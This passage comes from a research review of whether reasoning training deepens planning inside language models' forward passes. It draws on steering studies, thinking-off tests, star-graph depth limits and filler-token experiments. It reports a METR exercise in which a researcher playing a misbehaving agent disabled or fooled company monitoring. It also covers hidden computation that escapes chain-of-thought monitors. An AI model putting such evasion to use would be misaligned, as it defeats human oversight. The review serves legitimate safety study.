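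Accuracy did not change on three of the four benchmarks, although answers were less than half as long. On the hardest, AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%, or about two problems out of 30. Suppressing the same features in the trained model also shortened its answers, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy. Much of the extra writing therefore seems to contribute little to the answer, except perhaps on hard problems. But the model still wrote thousands of tokens without these features, so this doesn't mean that it had solved the problems internally.

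These features make the model continue reasoning when it might have stopped. They make the next word more likely, but nothing in the circuits suggests that the features represent what the model will try after "Wait".

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found an earlier cause of backtracking. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on the same reasoning text, and computed a steering vector for each model by subtracting its overall average activation from its average shortly before backtracking. The vectors worked best when computed from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the model changed course, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. At layer 10, the base model's vector made the distilled model backtrack about as readily as the distilled model's own vector did. The two vectors had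 a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

This result shows a weakness of crosscoders. A direction that exists in both models can have a new function after training, but a crosscoder would still classify it as a shared feature. So although Shi and colleagues found few new features in their GRPO models, training may have made larger changes to how the models use old ones.

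This direction is also the closest thing to a planning feature in any of these diffs, since it carries information from well before the model changes course and does not directly promote the word "wait". But it was active throughout much of the reasoning, often without any backtracking afterward, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was inactive. Steering with it makes the model backtrack more often, but this doesn't show that the model had already chosen to turn back at a particular point or what to try next. The direction may only mark a claim as doubtful. Ward and colleagues call their result an existence proof, and it covers one distilled model.

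In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features for the same two models. They estimated how much each feature raised or lowered the probability of "wait" just before the model wrote it, then examined the 50 with the strongest effect in each direction. Steering with some of them made the model return to its original approach, express uncertainty or recall loosely related facts. Adding others made the model wrap up and answer, while subtracting those same features made it reason for longer.

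The researchers demonstrated these behaviours on a single problem, which was to find three primes that add up to 100. They then tested four features on 100 mathematics problems, steering only the first 100 tokens of each answer. The median answer length grew by between 21% and 45%. Accuracy stayed between 79% and 84% with three of the features, close to the unsteered 81%, but fell to 61% with the fourth.

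Features like these influence more than one word because they affect what kind of passage comes next, but that is still much less than a plan. A feature for going back to the start selects a step that would suit almost any problem, and Troitskii and colleagues did not test whether the feature shapes the text before that step.

### Familiar behaviours at better moments

Hu, Ward, Troitskii and their colleagues all studied distilled models, so their findings may not apply to models trained with reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues tested both distillation and reinforcement learning by trying to turn base models into reasoning models without changing any weights.

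They first sorted the sentences each trained model wrote into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning behaviour, such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal. For each category, they then trained a vector that makes the base model's next token more like the trained model's.

They then ran both models side by side. Where the two agreed on the next token, the hybrid wrote that token. Where they disagreed, a classifier read the trained model's activations and chose a category, the researchers added its vector to the base model's activations, and the base model wrote the token. The base model thus did the writing, while the trained model determined when each behaviour should begin. These are some of the scores on MATH500:

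| Trained model | Kind of training | Base model | Hybrid | Trained model's score | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Imitation | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
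| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three benchmarks, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning, although Venhoff and colleagues steered only 5% to 12% of tokens. They report 11% recovery for distilled models, but their results for the four purely distilled models average closer to 8%. When they used random vectors instead of the trained ones, the hybrids did worse than the base models. When they chose categories at random, the hybrids recovered 20% to 28% of the gap.

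One study concludes that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, whereas imitation teaches it new ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracks features through reinforcement learning and finds that steering the base model with them recovers around 80% of the gain. Both results fit the view, familiar from the pass@k dispute, that reinforcement learning mostly selects among existing abilities.

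The 76% probably overstates how well the method works. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored slightly lower than the 7-billion-parameter one on both MATH500 and GSM8K, a set of school math problems, so something other than ability must have held it back. It may have had trouble with the format or with finishing its answers, and a hybrid could fix either problem without reasoning any better. For the 32-billion-parameter pair, recovery was 94% on GSM8K but only 60% on MATH500, so a good deal of the gain on harder problems remains unexplained.

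None of the vectors is known to be a planning feature. The subgoal vector would make a model write a subgoal, which is planning in text. But the timing still came from the trained model, and Venhoff and colleagues did not examine what the classifier detects in that model's activations. A model that sets a subgoal at the right moment may have some internal estimate of what remains to be done. If reinforcement learning has improved foresight, the improvement would affect the timing, and this experiment could not separate it from whatever else determines the timing.

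Shi and colleagues and Venhoff and colleagues both found that imitation changes a model more than reinforcement learning does. If they are right, diffs of distilled models should contain plenty of new features, and a planning feature among them would have had a fair chance of being found. However, imitation lacks the delayed reward that favours preparing for a later step, so reinforcement learning could still add latent planning that imitation doesn't. QwQ-32B had reinforcement learning after imitation, and its hybrid did as badly as those of the distilled models, so diffs of purely RL-trained models may be weak evidence about models that went through both.

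### Diffs of agentic models

No one seems to have published a comparison of a model's internals before and after training on long agent tasks. The closest work is *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026), which compares Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained through reinforcement learning to write tool calls in a fixed format.

Researchers trained 48 crosscoders, most of which reserved some features for each model. Steering the trained model with one of its reserved features raised its tool-calling score by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. The scoring is generous because a call counts if it names any tool listed in the prompt, even one that doesn't suit the task.

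The features that best distinguished tool use from ordinary text mostly detected the template of a tool call. When the researchers passed the base model's activations through the crosscoders, the model named a listed tool 6.8% of the time on average, up from 0%, but never produced the template. Reinforcement learning seems to have given the model a reliable way to start a tool call, much as reasoning training gives models ways to start rechecking their answers. The researchers stopped each response after 200 tokens and ran none of the calls, so the model never had to prepare for a later step that depended on a tool's result.

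## How well reasoning-trained models do with thinking switched off

A more direct test of where a model plans is to stop it from writing out its reasoning before it answers. The model should keep most of its gains from long-horizon training if that training deepened its latent planning, and lose most of them if the training taught it to plan in writing.

A model's score with thinking switched off can overstate or understate how much training deepened its internal planning. The trained model may score higher because it has learned more mathematics, rather than because it looks further ahead. It may also score lower only because it is not used to answering immediately, since in training it always wrote thousands of tokens first.

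### Three ways to restrict writing

*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a mathematics competition. The problem is to find xy, where x and y are greater than 1 and log_x(y^x) and log_y(x^(4y)) both equal 10. Taking out the exponents gives x · log_x(y) = 10 and 4y · log_y(x) = 10. The two logarithms are reciprocals, so multiplying the equations gives 4xy = 100, and therefore xy = 25. Researchers could restrict a model's writing on this problem in three ways.

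One way to switch thinking off is to give the model the problem and the start of a reply in which the thinking block is already closed and is empty or nearly empty. Ma and colleagues put one sentence in the block: "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model continues from there, and its answer can be any length.

**Truncation at a token budget.** The prompt gives the problem and asks the model to reason step by step. The model reasons as usual until it reaches a limit, such as 700 tokens. The software then closes the thinking block and adds "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer from the reasoning it has produced so far.

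To get an immediate answer, an evaluator could follow the problem with "Reply with the value of xy and nothing else", begin the model's reply with "Answer:", and limit the rest to a few tokens. The model then has to do the algebra in its activations.

Only a model's immediate answer tests what it can work out without writing. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that the prompt can still affect the result, because frontier models can use meaningless filler tokens to compute more before they answer.

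### An early result with an empty block

Ma and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, on seven sets of mathematics, programming and formal proof problems. When given an empty thinking block, the model used a fifth to a half as many tokens as it did with thinking. It did about as well as with thinking on the two formal proof sets. On the other five, it did worse with one attempt per problem but caught up with many attempts.

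Their most striking result comes from AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, where the model scored 51.3% with an empty block and 28.9% with thinking, using about 700 tokens per answer. But Ma and colleagues cut off the model's thinking slightly below the average length of its empty-block answers, so the comparison is between mostly finished solutions and interrupted reasoning. With around 3,500 tokens, thinking gave better results on single attempts.

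The model also kept writing out its solutions with thinking off. For the logarithm problem, the prompt asked for the answer directly, without a thinking process, but the model still wrote 373 tokens, starting with the rule for taking out exponents and numbering its equations. With thinking on, it wrote 6,099 tokens. It derived xy = 25 fairly early, then filled pages with checks, many of which involved trying one value after another. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, emptying the thinking block hardly shortened the output.

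Ma and colleagues showed that this distilled model could often do without a long search, but not that it could do without written steps. With an empty thinking block, it still did far better on AIME and LiveCodeBench than Qwen-32B-Instruct, which has the same architecture but no reasoning training, so something it had learned still helped. That could be better planning inside the forward pass or a habit of writing better solutions, and the comparison does not separate the two.

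### Reasoning outside the block

Many newer models are hybrids, which use the same weights with thinking on or off. When the user turns thinking off, the software usually inserts an empty thinking block. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the hybrid Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. The table gives each model's accuracy and average answer length in tokens. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

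| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 92.8% (4,384) | 82.9% (958) | 59.9% (703) |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% (11,395) | 24.0% (4,062) | 6.7% (1,729) |
| GPQA | 59.1% (7,451) | 47.9% (1,365) | 30.2% (775) |

Qwen3-8B seems to reason in its answers even with thinking switched off, so its accuracies don't show how much reasoning training improved what it can do without reasoning. It wrote more than the older model on every benchmark, and its answers contained words such as "wait" and "hmm", which the older model's never did. Wang and colleagues had another language model judge answers that Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters wrote with thinking off, and it found reasoning in 92% to 100% of them.

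The two models also differ in generation and pretraining, so Wang and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained one copy of the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 80,000 short answers and another on a mixture of short answers and long reasoning. With thinking off, the mixed copy scored 77.4% on MATH500 and the short-answer copy 53.1%, but the mixed copy also wrote 2,971 tokens per answer, compared with 430. On AIME 2024, the mixed copy scored 5% and the short-answer copy 2.3%, a difference of less than one problem in 30. The mixed copy wrote 854 tokens per answer there, compared with 583, and used almost no words of hesitation. The large gain therefore came with much longer answers, though AIME may be too hard for either copy to show an improvement.

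Some of the extra writing is unnecessary. With a revised training recipe, Wang and colleagues cut the average MATH500 answer from 1,085 tokens to 585, and hesitation words from 5,917 to 522, while largely keeping the accuracy. An answer of 585 tokens is still long enough to include a written plan. These models also learned by imitation, so the comparison doesn't test reinforcement learning.

### What reinforcement learning adds with thinking disabled

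Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that when reinforcement learning with thinking disabled raises a hybrid model's scores in that mode, most of the gain comes from the model starting to use good reasoning habits that it already had but used only with thinking on. If this is right, most of the gain isn't evidence that the model has learned to do more in its activations.

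The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters using GRPO on mathematics problems, always with an empty thinking block. Each step used 256 problems with five attempts at each, and the reward depended only on the final answer. An attempt could be up to 8,000 tokens long for the largest model and 16,000 for the others. They then tested the models on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024.

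Training raised the largest model's accuracy with thinking disabled from 17% to 43%. Its answers grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and the average number of phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" rose from 1.3 to 13. The original model scored 74% with thinking on, so training closed less than half of the original gap between the two modes.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how far the model's activations had moved towards its thinking mode. They had the original model read the same text with and without the empty block, and took the difference v between its average activations. For a trained model whose average activation on that text had shifted by δ, they computed

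α = (δ · v) / |v|²

The value α measures how far the activations have moved towards thinking mode, where 0 is no movement and 1 is the full difference between the modes. Training brought α to 0.56 in the largest model, 0.40 in the middle one and 0.21 in the smallest.

A model that had learned new mathematics might also write more, so this evidence doesn't prove that leakage caused the gain. To test whether it did, the researchers intervened in the largest model at three levels.

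Training had changed the original weights W₀ by ΔW. The researchers exaggerated this change by setting the weights to W₀ + cΔW, with c greater than 1. If training had moved the model towards its thinking mode, a larger change in the same direction should move it further, and it did. Accuracy reached 72% at c = 3, but it never exceeded the 74% that the original model scored with thinking on. Above c = 3, the answers became so long that many hit the token limit, and accuracy fell.

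The exaggerated models also began to write the marker that closes a thinking block, in 51% of answers when c was 3. Nothing in the training rewarded that marker, and the original model never wrote it in 1,260 answers with thinking disabled. When it appeared, it typically came 91% of the way through the answer, compared with 92% in thinking mode. The models were closing a block that they had never opened, at about the point where they would normally stop thinking and write up the solution. It is hard to explain this except as the old thinking mode coming back. (The accuracy figures are a little flattering, because the researchers tried out the values of c on the same 90 problems.)

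**Activations.** In each layer, the researchers found the eight directions that best separate the original model's two modes. While the trained model wrote its answers, they replaced its activations along these directions with the original model's values for the same text. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%, close to the original model's 18.9%. When they did the reverse, giving the original model the trained model's values, its accuracy rose to 30%. The table shows these effects as shares of the gain from training, along with two controls.

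| Directions exchanged in each layer | Gain removed from the trained model | Gain transferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight that separate the two modes | 75% | 50% |
| Eight along which ordinary activations vary most | 22% | 25% |
| Eight random ones | −3% | 10% |

Each accuracy comes from only 180 answers, so the shares could easily be off by 15 or 20 points, but the contrast with the random directions is still convincing. The 25% that remained does not look like planning inside the forward pass, because the patched model still wrote 4,200 tokens per answer, compared with 2,700 for the original.

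The prompts for the two modes differ only in the four tokens of the empty thinking block. When the researchers blocked attention to those tokens in the 5% of attention heads that attend to them most, the original model's activations moved 78% of the way to thinking mode. Doing the same to a random 5% of heads moved them 3%. The researchers then copied the output of single heads from the trained model into the original. One head in layer 18, which is among those that attend most to the empty block, produced 44% of the shift that training had caused. Training seems to have partly overridden the signal that switches thinking off. These tests used fixed text, so they measured activations, not accuracy.

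To find out why GRPO would do this, Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 answers from the original model to each of 256 training problems and divided them into groups of five. Within a group, correct answers resembled thinking-mode text slightly more than wrong ones. One update computed from these answers moved the model's activations a little towards thinking mode. When they shuffled the advantages within each group, the update moved the activations slightly the other way. So the reward for correct answers also favoured visible reasoning.

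### How much of the gain remains

One of their side experiments suggests that leakage doesn't fully explain the trained model's higher score. Zhu and colleagues steered the original model towards its thinking mode until it wrote about as many reflective phrases as the trained model. The steered model's answers averaged 6,200 tokens, nearly as many as the trained model's 7,200, but it scored only 29%, compared with 43% for the trained model. The 29% comes from just 90 answers, and steering is a crude method, but the trained model still seems to have used the same kind of writing more effectively.

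Liu and Honavar (2026) found a similar result in *Thinking Leakage*. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and MiniCPM4.1-8B with thinking disabled, using GRPO, supervised fine-tuning or a form of self-distillation, and tested them on 120 competition problems. At layer 20, they computed a single direction from the average activation with thinking off to the average with thinking on. They then shifted each trained model's activations back along this direction by the same distance that training had moved them.

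In the nine trained models that had improved and moved towards thinking mode, this correction removed between 42% and 79% of the gain, with around half removed for GRPO and around 60% for supervised fine-tuning. Pushing along a random direction made almost no difference. The same correction raised accuracy in two other models that had got worse in training and moved away from thinking mode, which suggests that it doesn't simply damage any model it is applied to.

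Liu and Honavar also steered the untrained models towards thinking mode and recovered 92% to 110% of the best trained model's gain. This doesn't show that training added nothing else, because the best results needed pushes of 1.5 to 2 times the full distance between the modes, while 500 steps of GRPO moved Qwen3-8B only about two-thirds of that distance. The steered models also used 1.5 to 1.9 times as many reasoning phrases per point of accuracy gained.

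So perhaps half of GRPO's gain with thinking disabled doesn't depend on this direction. Liu and Honavar warn against treating that half as a new ability to answer without thinking, because one direction may not capture all the leakage. The models could also still write out steps before answering. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to choose better steps or make fewer algebra mistakes, and either would raise accuracy without any plan forming before the text. Testing whether such a plan forms would require giving the same trained models the same problems and making them answer immediately.

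### Training a model to answer at once

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's immediate answers when it trains the model to answer directly. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used 40 kinds of small puzzles and calculations from the ReasoningGym collection. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model, with reinforcement learning either to write its reasoning before answering or to answer directly.

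They cut off the written reasoning at every token and measured how likely the model already was to give its final answer. After training, the cutoff point hardly changed that probability on 18 of the 40 tasks, so the model had largely settled on its answer before it began to write. On tasks where the reasoning mattered this little and an outside reader could also learn little about the answer from it, the copy that answered directly did about as well as, or better than, the copy that reasoned.

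This is better evidence for improved computation inside the forward pass than anything from the hybrid models, because training raised accuracy without the model having to write out its reasoning. But the improvement may not be planning. One of the tasks is to apply a series of operations to a matrix, and Yu and colleagues think the model learned shortcuts that avoid carrying out the steps. A shortcut learned by practising one type of puzzle is closer to a reliable routine than to planning, and the study doesn't show that it would help with an unfamiliar problem.

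A model with 3 billion parameters can apparently learn some small tasks without writing out its reasoning. But on the tasks with the largest gains, where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, its answers reliably came to depend more on the written reasoning.

### How long a task fits in an immediate answer

For the largest models, the best available figures are time horizons, which measure the hardest questions a model can handle by how long they take a skilled person. *Think Fast* (2026) tested models without written reasoning on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. It puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 3 minutes and finds that the horizon without written reasoning has doubled roughly once a year.

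In December 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with horizons doubling every 9 months. The older model's longer horizon doesn't mean it was better at this, because the two estimates use different questions and different figures for how long people take to answer them. The difference in growth rates compounds, so over three years, doubling every 9 months multiplies the horizon by 16, while doubling every year multiplies it by 8.

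Greenblatt used a language model to estimate how long people would need for each problem. If the model doubled every estimate, the horizon would be twice as long, but the growth rate would still be correct. If it overestimated the times only for hard problems, which just the newest models can solve, progress would look faster than it was. The 9-month figure and the gap between the two studies are therefore less certain than they appear.

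Both rates are slower than the growth of time horizons for agents that can write and use tools, so most of the growth in what agents can do must depend on the text they write, the tools they use or both. If long-horizon training had mainly deepened planning inside the forward pass, one would expect performance without writing to have roughly kept pace. However, a horizon that doubles every year is still growing quickly, and reinforcement learning could be responsible for part of that growth.

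*Think Fast* also uses a regression to relate performance without reasoning to a model's parameters, layers and pretraining compute. A regression across finished models can't confirm or rule out an effect of reinforcement learning. All three variables describe the model before any reinforcement learning, so an effect could show up only in the variation they don't explain. Newer models usually have more pretraining and more reinforcement learning, so the regression could attribute to pretraining some gains that came from later training. Newer models also have better data, which could produce an unexplained improvement without reinforcement learning.

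Outside researchers seldom get access to the models that would matter most for this question. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is an exception. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that began in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists performance without reasoning on four benchmarks among its tests.

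The progress report also describes an exercise in which a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, but monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempts almost immediately. METR concludes that current models would find such monitors very hard to beat. That conclusion holds only as long as a model can't work out a similar attack without writing it down.

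## How many planning steps fit in one forward pass

To count how many steps a model plans, researchers use puzzles where the right first move depends on a chain of steps of known length, and they make the model answer immediately. Time horizons measured without written reasoning don't show this number.

### A star with three branches

In a star graph, several branches of equal length run out from a central node. This one has three branches of three nodes each, and the model sees it only as a shuffled list of links:

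14–9, 5–2, 12–8, 17–11, 5–20, 8–3, 2–17, 5–12, 20–14

The model starts at the centre, node 5, and has to reach node 9. It must name only the first node on the way.

Node 5 is linked to 2, 12 and 20, and nothing near the centre shows which to choose. Each appears in exactly two links and begins a branch of the same length, so the branches differ only in what is at the far end. The model can follow all three branches outwards, or work backwards from the target, node 9. Node 9 is linked to 14, 14 to 20, and 20 to 5, so the answer is 20. Either way, the model has to connect one end of a branch to the other. A model that can't do this has to guess, and will be right a third of the time.

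The puzzle is easy when the model can write out its steps, because it can write 14, look up 14's other link and write 20. If it must answer immediately, it has to do all the lookups within one forward pass.

### Training at a single depth

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained models on star graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 branches. Each model trained on graphs of a single depth, meaning the number of nodes in each branch, and the only training target was the correct first node. The training therefore included no intermediate steps as targets and no shorter branches. The researchers used next-token training because reinforcement learning usually lets a model write out its reasoning before answering.

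Guessing is right half the time with two branches but only a tenth of the time with ten, so they converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here k is the number of branches. Guessing has a skill of 0 and perfect answers have a skill of 1. An accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

A model has latent planning capacity at a given depth if it beats guessing for at least one number of branches, on a test that a guesser would pass at most once in 100,000 tries. The researchers trained a fresh copy of each model at each depth, starting at three and going deeper until the model failed. They skipped depth two, where the answer is the node next to the target. By the same reasoning, depth three needs only two lookups, so one could subtract one from every depth reported below.

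| Model | Training examples | Greatest depth solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None, but three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

Going from a tiny transformer to GPT-4o therefore added only two steps. Giving the tiny transformer 32 layers instead of 8 added none.

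Accuracy fell abruptly with depth. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, was perfect at depth three but no better than chance at depth four. Models typically first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which is no better than guessing. They then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or memorised their training graphs without improving on new ones.

The exact ceilings are less certain than they appear in the table. At depth five, Qwen3-32B solved graphs with four and five branches almost perfectly but was at chance with two, three and ten. GPT-4o failed only with four branches. This pattern has no obvious explanation, so success probably depends partly on luck in the training run, and models might reach depth six with more runs or more data. GPT-5.4 also had a ceiling of five without examples in the prompt. At depth six it scored above chance for every number of branches, but with 100 questions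 per number of branches, none of these scores passed the strict test.

With three examples in the prompt and no training on the task, GPT-4o reached depth four and GPT-5.4 reached depth seven. GPT-5.4 is a reasoning model, and although the researchers turned its reasoning off, its reasoning training may have contributed to the difference. But the models are also generations apart and presumably differ in size and data.

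### Discovering a strategy and executing it

The best models trained on five-step problems could also solve problems with up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. So a network can carry out an eight-step search that it can't learn from eight-step problems alone.

The difference comes from the training signal. Searching backwards repeats the same lookup, so a model that can do it five times only needs to repeat it more times. A model that has learned none of the lookups gets the answer right only when every one works. If it learns three of the eight it needs, it does no better than with none, so training doesn't reinforce those three. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that the learner then has to search through every combination of possible operations. With ten candidates for each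 step, three steps would give 1,000 combinations and eight would give 100 million.

Execution has limits too. When Xu and colleagues tested trained models on longer branches, many of the wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch, including 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. That model apparently started from the target, made its usual number of lookups and stopped before reaching the first node.

The difficulty disappeared when models were trained to write out the nodes from the target back to the answer, which made each lookup a separate training target. All the Qwen models learned this within about 20 training updates and solved branches of 20 nodes almost perfectly.

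They then gradually removed the written nodes from the tiny transformer's training examples until it had to answer immediately. On graphs with two branches, it now solved problems of depth six, twice the depth it had learned to solve by itself. With more branches it still reached only depth three, so its capacity also limited how deep it could plan.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

Bachmann and Nagarajan had reported complete failure on star graphs. Their models had to produce the whole path. In next-token training, a model sees the correct path so far before it predicts each node. Once it has seen 20, it can find 14 by looking up the link that leads outwards from 20. It can learn to predict every node except the first this way without planning. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues.

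Their models did no better than guessing at the first node, even after training on 200,000 examples. When the researchers supplied a wrong first node, the models nearly always followed that branch to its end. The models learned the task easily when the researchers reversed the path so that it began at the target.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) and *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) both reproduced the failure. The 2025 paper also found that the first node is hard to learn by itself, so the cheat can't be the whole explanation. Xu and colleagues' results support this, since their models had to name only the first node and the tiny transformer still failed at depth four.

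*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results from a six-layer transformer. The model was trained on graphs of up to 41 nodes that required from 1 to 20 steps of lookahead, in equal proportions, and it learned to choose the next node almost perfectly at every depth. A copy trained on up to 12 steps also handled 13 and 14, but no more.

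They found that the network keeps a set of reachable nodes for each node and merges these sets from layer to layer. In the star above, one layer could record that 20 leads to 14 and that 14 leads to 9, and the next could combine the two to record that 20 leads to 9. Because the sets can double in size at every layer, a few layers can cover many steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that a suitably built transformer with k layers can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 33 steps for eight layers. So the number of layers can't explain why the tiny transformer stopped at three.

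Xu and colleagues reconcile the two results by distinguishing between discovering a search and executing it. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models had to discover the whole search at one depth, and most published tests of the first node used branches of four nodes, one more than the tiny transformer could manage. Saparov and colleagues' model could learn short searches first and then extend them.

This is plausible, but the two experiments differ in more than the mix of depths. Saparov and colleagues used 883 million training examples, nearly 9,000 times as many as Xu and colleagues gave their tiny transformer. Saparov's network also let each token draw on later tokens, which ordinary language models can't do. Saparov and colleagues did show that the mix matters, since a model trained on the same number of random graphs, where long searches are rare, did badly on long searches. But a direct test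 would remove the short searches and keep everything else the same.

Even with mixed depths, fewer of Saparov and colleagues' training runs succeeded as the graphs grew, and larger models did not clearly help. Letting the model write out its search made the task easier to learn, but the model still struggled on larger graphs.

### What this implies for reinforcement learning on long tasks

A reward for the final answer carries even less information than the training signal Xu and colleagues used. They gave their models the correct node for every graph during training, whereas a reward shows only whether the model's choice was right. On a star graph with three branches, a model that guesses would earn the reward a third of the time without searching.

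Reinforcement learning on long tasks is therefore unlikely, by itself, to create a long latent plan from nothing, though it can still reinforce a plan the model writes out.

But developers usually train models on tasks of varying depth. In a collection of software bugs, some need changes to one file and others to many. A model that has learned to anticipate one later edit could learn to anticipate two or three, much as the models trained on five steps went on to solve eight. The easier tasks may therefore provide the curriculum that Xu and colleagues deliberately left out.

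Some theory supports this. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) analyses a simplified form of reinforcement learning and proves that moving from shallow problems to deep ones keeps the number of examples needed from growing exponentially. According to *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), this progression can arise by itself when training mixes problems of different lengths, although learning stalls at large gaps in difficulty. However, the first result concerns reasoning that a model generates step by step, and the second does not cover planning or search.

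Real tasks also contain clues that star graphs exclude. In the online shop, `checkout.py` probably imports the function from `prices.py` by name, so a model can find the connection without tracing a long chain. The repair also involves only a function, its caller and a test, which is well within a ceiling of five steps. But working out an edit takes far more computation than looking up a link, so fewer such steps would fit in one pass. A model could therefore form a latent plan covering three files within the depth ceiling, but a detailed latent plan for a repair with hundreds of tool calls seems very unlikely.

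### Chains of facts

Multi-hop recall tests only whether a model can carry out steps, because the question specifies them. To answer "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" without writing out its reasoning, a model has to find Steven Spielberg and then his year of birth.

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on such questions with reasoning turned off, and reported detailed results for a DeepSeek, a Kimi and a Nemotron model. When the models had to rely on memory, they correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions and at most 12% of those with four or more steps. The researchers used only questions for which the model knew every separate fact, so missing knowledge does not explain the errors.

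The models did much better when the prompt stated the facts, even though the names were invented and 16 irrelevant chains were mixed in. All three got at least 94% of three-step questions right. Kimi's accuracy fell to 81% at four steps, 58% at five and 29% at six.

The three models did worse when the question didn't specify a route. Given a random graph of 50 to 60 nodes, they could almost always name a neighbour of a given node, but named a node exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. Following a route given in the question seems much easier than searching for one, which is a reason not to treat results on fact chains as a measure of planning.

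Recall from memory may fail because the model finds the first fact too late. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier evidence that higher layers often don't use the first fact even when the model has retrieved it correctly. In one of those earlier experiments, researchers corrected up to 66% of wrong answers by copying activations from a late layer back into an earlier one. In those cases, the model had apparently found the equivalent of "Spielberg" but had too few layers left to look up the date.

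*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that even two steps can be too many for a smaller model. The researchers trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of general text. In the prompt, they gave three people's birth years, said which other people were born in the same years, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. No model reliably did better than guessing. The larger models in *ImplicitHop* must have gained the ability from their size, their data or later training, but these studies can't separate the three.

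*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports that, with reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2 solved 23.2% of arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations and GPT-5.5 solved 99.8%. These results are less reliable than those for open models because the researchers could not force either model to begin with its answer. If the results are right, the number of specified steps a model can complete in an immediate answer is growing quickly, although choosing the steps is a different skill.

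### Filler tokens

Filler tokens are tokens, such as dots or a counting sequence, that are the same for every question. If a model answers better with filler between the question and the answer, it may be using the extra positions for computation that it doesn't write down.

Ryan Greenblatt found that recent models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, benefit from filler without being trained to use it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites one of his tests, in which using a count to 300 as filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step recall from 18% to 34%. A 2023 experiment found no benefit in an earlier commercial model.

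Brauer and colleagues repeated the test on open models. Two of their tasks were to add two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and to solve a short chain of equations:

| Model | Two facts, without filler | Two facts, with filler | Equations, without filler | Equations, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% | 31% | 61% |
| Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% | 18% | 36% |
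| Kimi K2.5 | 39% | 48% | 31% | 46% |

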